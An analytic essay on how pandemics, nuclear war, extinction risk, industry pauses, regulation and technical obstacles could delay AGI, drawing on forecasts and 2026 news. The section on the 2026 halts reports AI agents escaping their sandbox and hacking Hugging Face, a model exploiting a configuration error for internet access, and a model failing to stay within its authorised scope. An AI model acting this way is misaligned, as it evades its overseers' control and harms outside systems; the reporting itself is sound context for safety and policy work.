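A pandemic that kills a million people kills about one person in 8,500, which need not affect AI research at all. Samotsvety counts four pandemics of this size: the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. All four came after AI became a research field in 1956, and none of them stopped it. With no serious damage in four cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a one-in-six chance that the next such pandemic would seriously damage AI research. Samotsvety's estimate implies a 2.5% chance of such a pandemic each year, so the chance of one that does this damage is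 about 0.4% a year.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks reached a similar rate by counting deadlier pandemics. Bridget Williams, who summarised their arguments with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that most teams thought a disease had killed over 1% of humanity within five years about once every 300 years. Most forecasters put today's risk from natural diseases lower than that, because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck peoples with no immunity, as smallpox did in the Americas. In a connected world, only a new disease could find so many people unprotected. Small outbreaks are far more likely. The tournament's forecasters expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get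 right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

One Samotsvety forecaster gave 20% to a conflict between China and Taiwan and only 5% to all other wars. Anyone who has already added a delay for Taiwan would therefore count much of the 23% figure for war twice. Wars elsewhere may have little effect on AI progress. AI advanced quickly during two years of war in Ukraine, in which Samotsvety estimated about 200,000 deaths.

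Newer estimates cover outbreaks that people cause, by accident or on purpose. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that causes 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after forecasters saw the results of a trial in which language models didn't help novices with laboratory work. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. The risk will probably grow as AI improves.

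### How a severe pandemic would slow the research

Deaths among researchers would probably matter least. The 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population. Losing that share of AI researchers would slow progress much less than losing half of them, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed thought even losing half would slow progress less than halving most other inputs.

Closed workplaces would do more damage. In April 2020, Kyle Myers and colleagues surveyed about 4,500 scientists in the United States and Europe and found that their average working week had fallen from 61 hours to 54. Scientists who depended on physical laboratories had lost 30–40% of their research time, while mathematicians and computer scientists had lost the least. AI researchers can work from home, but chip factories and building sites need workers present.

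A deadlier disease could keep essential workers at home too. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 academic review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, describes two scenarios for an engineered pandemic. A "wildfire" pandemic spreads so fast that food, water, power and policing break down. A "stealth" pandemic has a long incubation period and infects most people before anyone falls ill. Data centres can't run without electricity, however many researchers survive, so the delay to AGI would depend on how soon engineers got the grid running and factories reopened.

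### How likely a nuclear war is, and how large

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so forecasts of nuclear war rest mostly on judgement. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median specialist said 5%, or about 0.25% a year, and the median superforecaster said 1%, or about 0.05% a year. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* estimated a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022. It judged this to be about the same as the risk in a typical year of the Cold War, and considered an accident or false alarm the most likely cause of escalation.

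Median forecasts don't show how much individual forecasters disagree. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, their estimates ranged from 0.000000005% to 0.02%, a four-million-fold difference.

A single bomb is much more likely than a war that ends industrial civilisation. The Metaculus question *Will a nuclear weapon be detonated as an act of war by 2050?* (tetraspace, 2020) stood at 25% in November 2025. If anyone uses a nuclear weapon by 2050, the site's users expect a median of about 15 detonations, with a range of 2 to 434. In a small poll, 16 Metaculus users gave an 8% chance that the total explosive power would exceed 1,000 megatons if any weapon was used. Together, these forecasts imply about a 2% chance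 of a war that large by 2050.

A nuclear war with more than 100 detonations would probably disrupt AI research everywhere. Seventeen Metaculus users gave a 95% chance that world trade in goods would then fall by at least a tenth for a year or more. On another Metaculus question, 26 users gave a 60% chance that a war of this size would kill over a billion people within a decade. These groups are too small for the exact numbers to be reliable.

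Where the war happens also matters. The specialists in the 2024 survey spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries: Russia and NATO, China and the United States, the two Koreas, India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran. War in Korea would threaten the factories that make much of the memory for AI chips. War between China and the United States might well begin over Taiwan. The median specialist gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. A war over Taiwan that turned nuclear would cause a much longer delay than the loss of the island's factories alone.

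Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war between India and Pakistan might block enough sunlight to ruin harvests worldwide, even though the war wouldn't hit the main makers of AI chips. Scientists disagree about how bad this "nuclear winter" would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team that predicts over two billion deaths from an Indian–Pakistani war and over five billion from one between Russia and the United States. Another team expects much less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere, and so a milder effect. If the first team is right, even a distant war would force governments to put food before computing for years, whereas a milder winter might cost AI companies outside the war zone little more than some trade and investment.

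### What past catastrophes did to output and technology

The table shows four cases in which war, depression or disease reduced economic output. The figures for France and Japan come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, those for the United States from official statistics, and those for the world from the International Monetary Fund.

| Catastrophe | Fall in real output | Output passed its earlier level in |
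|---|---|---|
| First World War, France | over a third, 1913–1918 | about 1923 |
| Great Depression, United States | about a quarter, 1929–1933 | 1936 |
| Second World War, Japan | about half, 1944–1945 | about 1953 |
| COVID-19, world | about 3%, 2019–2020 | 2021 |

Japan lost half its output, and two cities to nuclear weapons, yet its output was back at its wartime level within a decade. However, Japan had American aid and a growing world economy to sell to, and a country recovering from a worldwide catastrophe would have neither.

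The First World War split scientists into two camps, and the boycott of German and Austrian scientists continued after the fighting ended. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad published fewer papers in top journals after 1914, and that less of their work contributed to patents. AI research also depends on ideas that cross borders, so a war could slow it even in countries that weren't bombed.

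The evidence from the Depression is mixed. American patent applications fell by over 40%, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noted. Yet the economic historian Alexander Field argues that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the century in the United States, judging by the growth in output from the same labour and capital. Companies kept improving their methods while sales were poor, and governments kept building roads and power networks. Patents and productivity measure different things, and neither shows how a depression would affect a technology that needs hundreds of billions of dollars of new equipment a year.

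The Second World War sped up progress in computing. American economic output almost doubled between 1939 and 1944, and governments paid for technology that might help them win. British codebreakers built the electronic computer Colossus, and the US Army paid for another, ENIAC, to calculate the paths of shells. The economist William Nordhaus, who traced the cost of computing back to the nineteenth century, found that it began to fall much faster around the time of the war. In Germany, Konrad Zuse had a working programmable computer by 1941, but an air raid destroyed it two years later.

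COVID-19 was a much smaller shock, and AI kept progressing during it. OpenAI published GPT-3, then by far the largest language model, in May 2020. Six months later, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins with an accuracy that surprised biologists. Graphics cards did sell for well above their list prices in 2021, partly because cryptocurrency miners wanted them too. Experts had expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take at least two years, but several were ready within one.

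Wars and pandemics have sped up the technologies that governments thought they needed most, at least in countries whose laboratories survived. They have also delayed other work, as when Britain shut down its television service from 1939 to 1946. Governments now regard AI as militarily important, so they would probably prioritise it. But the American computer industry developed far from the fighting of the Second World War. A nuclear war between great powers might leave nowhere comparably safe, and the production of today's AI chips depends on suppliers in several of the countries most likely to be involved.

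### Recovery after a collapse

A worse catastrophe could cause a collapse, in which most of the world loses its industry, large-scale trade and central governments. Industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so writers on recovery have to argue from partial cases. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks survivors would probably rebuild. They would have books, tools and ruined machines to learn from, and unlike the first people to industrialise, they would know that industrialisation was possible. Hiroshima regained its pre-war population in about 13 years, although it had help from the rest of Japan.

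MacAskill worries mainly about fuel, because Britain industrialised on coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and people have already burned much of the easily reached coal. Survivors might have to rely on charcoal, hydropower and whatever they could salvage. ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that a civilisation weakened by one disaster is less able to deal with the next. A second epidemic or a failed harvest could undo years of rebuilding.

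A society that fell back to pre-industrial methods and redeveloped at the historical pace would need about 250 years to make today's AI chips again. About 175 years passed between Britain's first cotton mills and the first transistor, and another 75 or so between the transistor and the chips that train today's AI. Surviving knowledge would shorten the recovery, perhaps greatly, but a smaller population would lengthen it, because making advanced chips takes thousands of specialised suppliers and enough customers to pay for them. Anything from several decades to several centuries seems possible. In a forecast that ends in 2100, most delays in that range would look the same as AGI never arriving.

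The next table applies the earlier formula for expected delay to three of these events. The yearly chances come from the estimates above, but the net delays are guesses. The two-month delay is for a pandemic like COVID-19. The twenty-year delay for a nuclear war is an average over recoveries as quick as Japan's and collapses that last much longer.

| Event | Yearly chance | Assumed net delay | Added to a 5-year forecast | Added to a 24-year forecast |
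|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic kills over a million people in a year | 2.5% | 2 months | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| Pandemic kills over 1% of people | 0.3% | 3 years | 2 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Nuclear war kills ten million (superforecasters) | 0.05% | 20 years | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| Nuclear war kills ten million (specialists) | 0.25% | 20 years | 3 months | 14 months |

Common pandemics add the least to AGI timelines because they hardly slow research. Nuclear war adds the most under the specialists' estimate, although even that estimate implies a 94% chance of no nuclear war in 24 years.

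### Extinction before AGI

The risk of human extinction lowers the chance that AGI ever arrives. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The organisers counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction. Hadshar breaks down the superforecasters' answers by cause.

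| Cause | Over 10% of people die within five years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural and engineered diseases | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural events | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

All these figures are for the period up to 2100. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

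Extinction caused by AGI can't delay AGI, because AGI has to exist first. A forecaster who subtracted the full 1% would be removing some futures in which AGI had already arrived. The AI row also includes disasters caused by weaker systems, but these are probably a small part of it. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and the probability of extinction at 1% when told to assume AGI by 2070. They evidently expected most of the danger to come with AGI or after it.

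AI that falls short of AGI could still interrupt progress towards AGI by helping someone engineer a disease or by drawing countries into a war. One Samotsvety forecaster gave a 20% chance that AI would be involved in over a million deaths in a single year of the coming decade, even if nobody built superintelligence.

The superforecasters' estimates for the three causes of extinction other than AI add up to only 0.09%, but subtracting their AI estimate from their total leaves 0.62%. The results differ because forecasters estimated the total separately, and medians of separate questions needn't add up. Some may also have allowed for dangers that nobody had named. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median expert on biological risks put extinction from an engineered disease at 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. But only seven of these experts answered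 the final survey, and the organisers had recruited partly among people already concerned about human extinction.

ÓhÉigeartaigh's review also finds that human extinction from causes other than AI would be hard to bring about. One study he cites uses the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the risk from natural events such as asteroids and eruptions below 1 in 870,000 a year. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could kill everyone, and thinks nuclear war is unlikely to do so directly. He is less sure about engineered diseases. The philosopher Toby Ord gives these a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, while other researchers think they are extremely unlikely to cause extinction. Ord puts the total risk from all causes at 1 in 6, and the risk from AI alone at 1 in 10. ÓhÉigeartaigh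 considers such numbers partly guesswork.

Newer forecasts have not raised the estimated risk from causes other than AI. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes that kill over a tenth of humanity. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives a 15% chance of one by 2100 from any cause and 10% from AI. That leaves about 5% for other causes, or roughly 0.07% a year. If AI progresses slowly, the total is smaller and experts attribute about 30% of it to AI, which again leaves about 5% for other causes.

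Extinction risk barely changes a forecast of a few decades, because so little of the risk falls within that period. The higher of the superforecasters' two figures, 0.62% by 2100, implies a risk of about 0.008% a year, or 0.2% over 24 years. A distribution shaped like the institute's AGI forecast, with a median of 2050, would then have to reach 50.1% instead of 50%, which would delay the median by about three weeks. Natural events alone would delay it by about seven hours. Ord's estimates, excluding AI, total roughly 7% a century, far above the superforecasters', and would delay it by about six months.

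## Pauses and regulation

Companies and governments can also slow AI on purpose. Between August and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their most advanced models more than once, usually for days or weeks. A law or treaty could last for years, and one probably becomes more likely as AI approaches human ability.

### The halts of 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other developers reported milder incidents. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its next model, Astra, and slowed work on the model. This may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

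Most of the halts affected either the pre-training stage, in which a model learns general abilities from an enormous dataset, or the reinforcement learning stage, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Company | What it held back | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Before 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | At least ten days |
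| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning | August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Open-ended |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | November to January | At least six weeks |

Neither company stopped all its research. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work during its August halt, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic's halt as partial too.

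The September pause was wider. After a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. They found several, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

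Anthropic's latest delay came about because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted stronger safeguards first. He says no incident prompted it. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but not all, of the lost time. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

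Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October filing for a stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. So the delay is probably real, though Anthropic is the only source for its exact length.

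The new safeguards may cause a longer delay than the pauses did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models adds about 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored. If OpenAI monitored all its research this way, the same chips would do a sixth less research. With compute tripling every year, that would set the company back by about two months, longer than either of its timed pauses. The true delay is shorter because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything.

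### Which kinds of slowing would delay AGI

A pause at one company delays AGI only if that company would have got there first, and then by no more than its lead. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for six, its nearest rival builds AGI two months later than the leader would have. Leads were short in late 2026. By some assessments, Google's Gemini 4 had overtaken both Claude and ChatGPT in coding and several other areas, according to the South Korean outlet OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*

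Delaying a release has even less effect on research, because the developer can keep using the model internally. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result, but he meant its lead over competitors. A long delay would, however, reduce the revenue that pays for new chips.

Release delays affect forecasts that require a public announcement or a commercial system, such as those from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute. If a company built AGI and kept it secret for two years, AGI would arrive two years after it was built under both definitions.

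Anthropic has also begun to delay its own use of new models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, but researchers can still get help from the previous model during the wait. They lose only the new model's advantage over it. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, a 14-day wait would set research back by little more than one day.

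Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. With the same 10% advantage, a 90-day wait would delay research by about eight days per model. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 45 days per model, and no company could go through more than about four such generations in a year. Such a rule would most affect forecasts in which AI rapidly improves itself, which give the earliest dates, and would hardly affect forecasts based on steady progress.

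Slowing the whole industry would prevent rivals from overtaking a company that waits. But companies can't simply agree on this among themselves. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination raise legal problems and would need government support. A voluntary agreement also lasts only as long as every important member wants it to.

Legal limits bind even companies that would rather not slow down, but how much they delay AGI depends on what they limit. Compulsory tests and audits might add weeks to each model, while a cap on the computing power of training runs could add years. OpenAI proposes a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which would not delay AGI if it applied only above human level. But OpenAI also wants developers to prove that their safeguards work before they pass successive thresholds, starting with evidence that people can still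 monitor the models, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That rule could cause a long delay if one of the thresholds lay below AGI and monitoring kept getting harder.

### The proposals and their opponents

The leading AI companies prefer the word "pacing" to "pausing", and by August they had signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some work but neither was stopping.

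Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He hoped the plan would provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, which he thought could greatly reduce the danger, but he did not forecast that the plan would work.

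Amodei still opposes a full stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the United States has enough of a lead over China to manage the first risk. He asks Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. He also doubts that the proposed audits would force careless companies to change, and reports that evaluators have not received quite the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised.

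David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of using safety law to burden its competitors. He says its lobbyists want the rules to cover any model trained with 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of what leading models use, so a start-up adapting someone else's model could face the full set of duties. His objection to the threshold is reasonable, but Congress could set the threshold a hundred times higher and still cover the companies whose speed determines when AGI arrives.

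President Trump opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, though he also wants people to watch it carefully. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of those measures limits how fast the companies may advance.

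In Congress, by contrast, Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports that calls for restrictions are growing. Even a sympathetic Congress would need Trump's signature on a bill or enough votes to override his veto.

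The United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Its aims are to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing models, keep human judgement in control and let each government warn the other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. When the two presidents met in November, they agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but they left this out of their written statements. The talks could make a later treaty easier to negotiate, but so far they have produced no limit on training.

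### How likely a binding slowdown is

Few people have published a probability for a binding slowdown. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, gives a 15% chance that talks with China would end in a well-designed pause if the United States decided today that it wanted one and opened negotiations. He calls that premise a crazy hypothetical under Trump. If the chance of such a decision were 20%, the chance of a pause by this route would be 3%.

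Without that condition, he gives about a 40% chance that the two countries will agree to a good pause before the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This estimate takes into account that the government might change and that an AI disaster might frighten the public. He expects the point of no return to come well after AGI, with a 50% chance that the gap exceeds ten years, so many of the pauses in his 40% would start too late to delay AGI.

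Suppose a quarter of these pauses came before AGI. The chance of a pause before AGI would then be 10%. Alexander thinks a good pause could delay AGI by 20 to 50 years, and a 10% chance of even a 20-year delay would add two years to the average date. His median would move from 2034 to about 2036 if a pause were equally likely whether AGI would otherwise come early or late. He thinks pauses are more likely if AI takes longer, which would make the change smaller. He assumed no international pause when he gave his published dates, so this adjustment doesn't count the same delay twice.

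A decades-long pause would also leave more time for other catastrophes. Alexander estimates that over a 30-year pause, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. Together, these estimates imply about a one-in-seven chance that AGI would never arrive.

Lesser measures are more likely than the treaty he has in mind. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that there was a 30% chance of regulation delaying AGI past 2043, and they counted any rules that would do so, including national ones.

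### When developers could catch up

A cap on the size of training runs might not slow algorithmic progress much. At the illustrative rates used earlier, compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x. If the largest training run were frozen at its present size and algorithms kept improving at that rate, five years of progress would take just over 11 years.

If the freeze ended after three years, developers could use the chips they had gathered to catch up quickly, provided that revenue from AI services had kept paying for new chips. They could move to training runs 64 times larger without waiting for three years of growth. The net delay might shrink to the months needed to prepare and complete those runs.

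Much more of the delay would remain after a pause ended if the rules also limited chip production, or if investors stopped paying for data centres that developers couldn't fully use, because the supply of chips would then have to grow again from a low level. Alexander would rather limit training to a slow, agreed rate than stop it, partly because better algorithms and hardware would eventually let small groups outside the agreement race ahead. A pause that lasted for decades would need tighter controls every few years to have the same effect.

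Catching up also depends on how much work remains after a ban, so a ban of the same length causes a longer net delay when AGI is close. If AGI needs only one more large training run when a three-year ban begins, developers can't finish until the ban ends, however many chips and ideas they accumulate, and AGI arrives three years late. If 20 years of work remained, they could recover most of the lost time afterwards.

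### Technologies that regulation slowed

Nuclear power shows how long a slowdown can last. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected about 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but only about 100 were operating that year. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for about 30 years. Stricter safety rules and public opposition raised costs and lengthened construction. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects expensive, so regulation explains only part of the shortfall.

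France, by contrast, went from getting less than a tenth of its electricity from nuclear plants in 1974 to about three-quarters by 1990. Opposition in one country didn't stop the technology elsewhere, and AGI has to be built in only one place. Nuclear power also needs hundreds of costly plants to make much difference to the world's energy, whereas a single company could build the first AGI. Regulation of driverless cars similarly restricts their use more than their invention. Alexander estimates that it has delayed Waymo, Google's sister company, by about five years.

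Genetic engineering is a closer match for the voluntary pauses of 2026. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers largely complied until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the pause with safety rules in February 1975. By 1978 scientists had made bacteria produce human insulin, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. The pause lasted about seven months and did no obvious lasting harm to progress. It was easier to keep than a pause in AI would be, because almost no company's income depended on the experiments.

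### Why the risk of a halt rises with progress

Unlike most of the interruptions considered so far, a deliberate halt becomes more likely as AI advances, because the abilities that bring AGI closer also frighten people. OpenAI slowed down partly because of what Astra could do. Amodei thought pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and a swarm of agents attacked Hugging Face. He fears that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

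Suppose the danger comes from AI's abilities, and there is a 20% chance that some system short of AGI alarms governments enough to stop development. A forecaster who expects AGI in one year and one who expects it in 24 should then both start from a 20% chance of a halt, since AI has to pass through the same abilities however quickly it advances. A constant hazard rate would instead make a halt seem far less likely to the first forecaster than to the second.

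The speed of AI progress still matters, because governments need time to react. If AI went from alarming to fully general in six months, Congress might not have passed a law by the time AGI arrived, and a treaty with China would probably take even longer. AI's growing economic and military value would also give companies and armed forces more reason to resist a halt. The chance of a halt is therefore probably lower for a one-year forecast than for a ten-year forecast, but much higher than a constant 2% a year implies.

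## Unforeseen technical obstacles

A forecaster can list reasons a government might halt AI research, but not technical problems that nobody has met yet. She can still estimate how much delay such problems usually cause by looking at how late comparable projects finished or how wrong her own earlier models were. Failing that, she can reserve some probability for being wrong in a way she can't describe.

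### Overruns in comparable projects

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team writing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When Kahneman asked how similar teams had done, one member recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) uses the story to explain reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's result from the results of similar past projects. The forecaster doesn't have to name the problems ahead, because the past results already reflect the unexpected problems those projects ran into.

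Large engineering projects usually finish late. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014) found that eight in ten large dams finished late, with an average overrun of 44% and a median of 27%. In a sample from *How to Solve Big Problems* (2022), NASA missions ran 57% late on average, with a median of 35%. A fifth of the nuclear projects in *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) took more than twice the planned time. If AGI overran by 27–35%, the medians for dams and NASA missions, it would arrive 16 to 21 months late on a five-year forecast and six to eight years late on a 24-year one.

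Software might seem a closer match. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected data on 5,392 IT projects. The median project cost what its planners expected, but the average one cost 1.8 times as much, because a few went disastrously wrong. Schedules had a long tail too. Among projects that ran more than 8% late, the fitted curve gives

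chance of taking more than *x* times the planned time = (*x* / 1.08)^(−2.3).

By this formula, about a quarter of the late projects took over twice as long as planned, and 3% took over five times as long. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors think these extreme delays come from parts that depend on one another. They simulated how single random faults spread through a system of 300 components, where half had no connections and one was connected to 75 others. Most faults stayed small, but a few spread through much of the system.

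These were mostly small projects, with a median budget of $700,000. Flyvbjerg's data on large projects look worse. In 91.5% of them, costs or schedules or both overran, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*

However, AI research fits the comparison poorly. Planners leave problems out of construction schedules, sometimes because they want approval. A forecast that extends METR's time-horizon trend is based on what developers achieved between 2019 and 2026, so it already includes the time they lost to failed experiments. Adding a 30% overrun would count ordinary setbacks twice. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) points out that the method assumes a project will do no better or worse than similar past ones. For AI, the most similar past project is probably earlier AI research.

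Company deadlines are more like construction schedules. In late 2025, the most optimistic people at Anthropic and OpenAI expected AGI in 2027 or 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It is sensible to add a typical overrun to dates like these. SpaceX may be the best guide, since almost all its missions in the sample flew late but it still worked faster than NASA.

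Several developers are also trying to build AGI, and only the first to succeed sets the date. If three companies each had an independent one-in-four chance of taking twice as long as planned, there would be a 1.6% chance that all three did. But they use much the same methods, so a serious obstacle would probably delay all of them. The IT data leave out projects that were abandoned, as 40% of the curriculum projects were.

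### The AI Futures Project's adjustments

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model predicts when an automated coder, a milestone short of AGI, will arrive. With Eli Lifland's settings, the median was late 2030. He didn't fully trust the model, and his own median was mid-2032. He also pushed back the date by which he was 90% confident an automated coder would exist, from 2062 to 2085.

His main reason was that the model probably contained mistakes he didn't know about. He also worried about its assumption that training data improve in step with algorithms, and guessed that treating data separately would lengthen the forecast a bit. Measured from December 2025, his median wait grew by 30%, from about 5 years to 6.5. The 30% increase happens to be close to the median overruns for dams and NASA missions. The wait for 90% confidence grew by over 60%.

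Lifland had made a similar allowance before. The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone, but he said 2030 because he suspected errors in the model. By December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than 2028. He made a smaller allowance the second time because the group had tested its new model better.

But Lifland's evidence that the first allowance was right came mostly from the new model rather than from events. The group's median for full coding automation had moved three to five years later mainly because the group changed how it estimated AI's contribution to AI research. Then, in early 2026, AI progressed faster than the group expected. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's median to mid-2030 and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's November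 forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 implies full coding automation by then. If that prediction is right, even December 2028 was too late, and Lifland's allowance made his forecast worse.

Kokotajlo didn't know in December whether the model was too optimistic or too pessimistic. He kept its median and widened the distribution at both ends, leaving a 6% chance that AGI wouldn't exist by 2050. He was unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current methods, but took seriously those about continual learning and the amount of data AI needs to learn something.

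Lifland repeated his two reasons in August 2026, when a third member, Brendan Halstead, added his own forecast. The model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, the AI Futures Project reports. In effect he reserved probability for the model being wrong. If *w* is the amount reserved,

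chance by a given year = (1 − *w*) × chance if the model is right + *w* × chance if it is wrong.

If a wrong model means no automated coder by 2035, Halstead's cuts imply a *w* of about one in eight. Like the chance that AGI never arrives, this doubt usually moves the median slightly and the late dates much more. The model can supply at most 87.5% of the probability, so the date for 90% confidence depends on what the forecaster expects if the model is wrong. Small doubts about a model can therefore produce dates like 2085.

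### Scarce training data

Some of the suspected obstacles are specific, and the oldest of these is the shortage of data that Lifland worries about. Developers train language models on human-written text, and the supply grows slowly. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially. Good code, mathematics, medical text and text in languages other than English are especially scarce.

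Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, or word fragments, after allowing for quality and repeated use. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Under a common rule, training data should grow with the square root of compute, so data should double every year if compute quadruples. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. Three more doublings would use up the stock in 2028.

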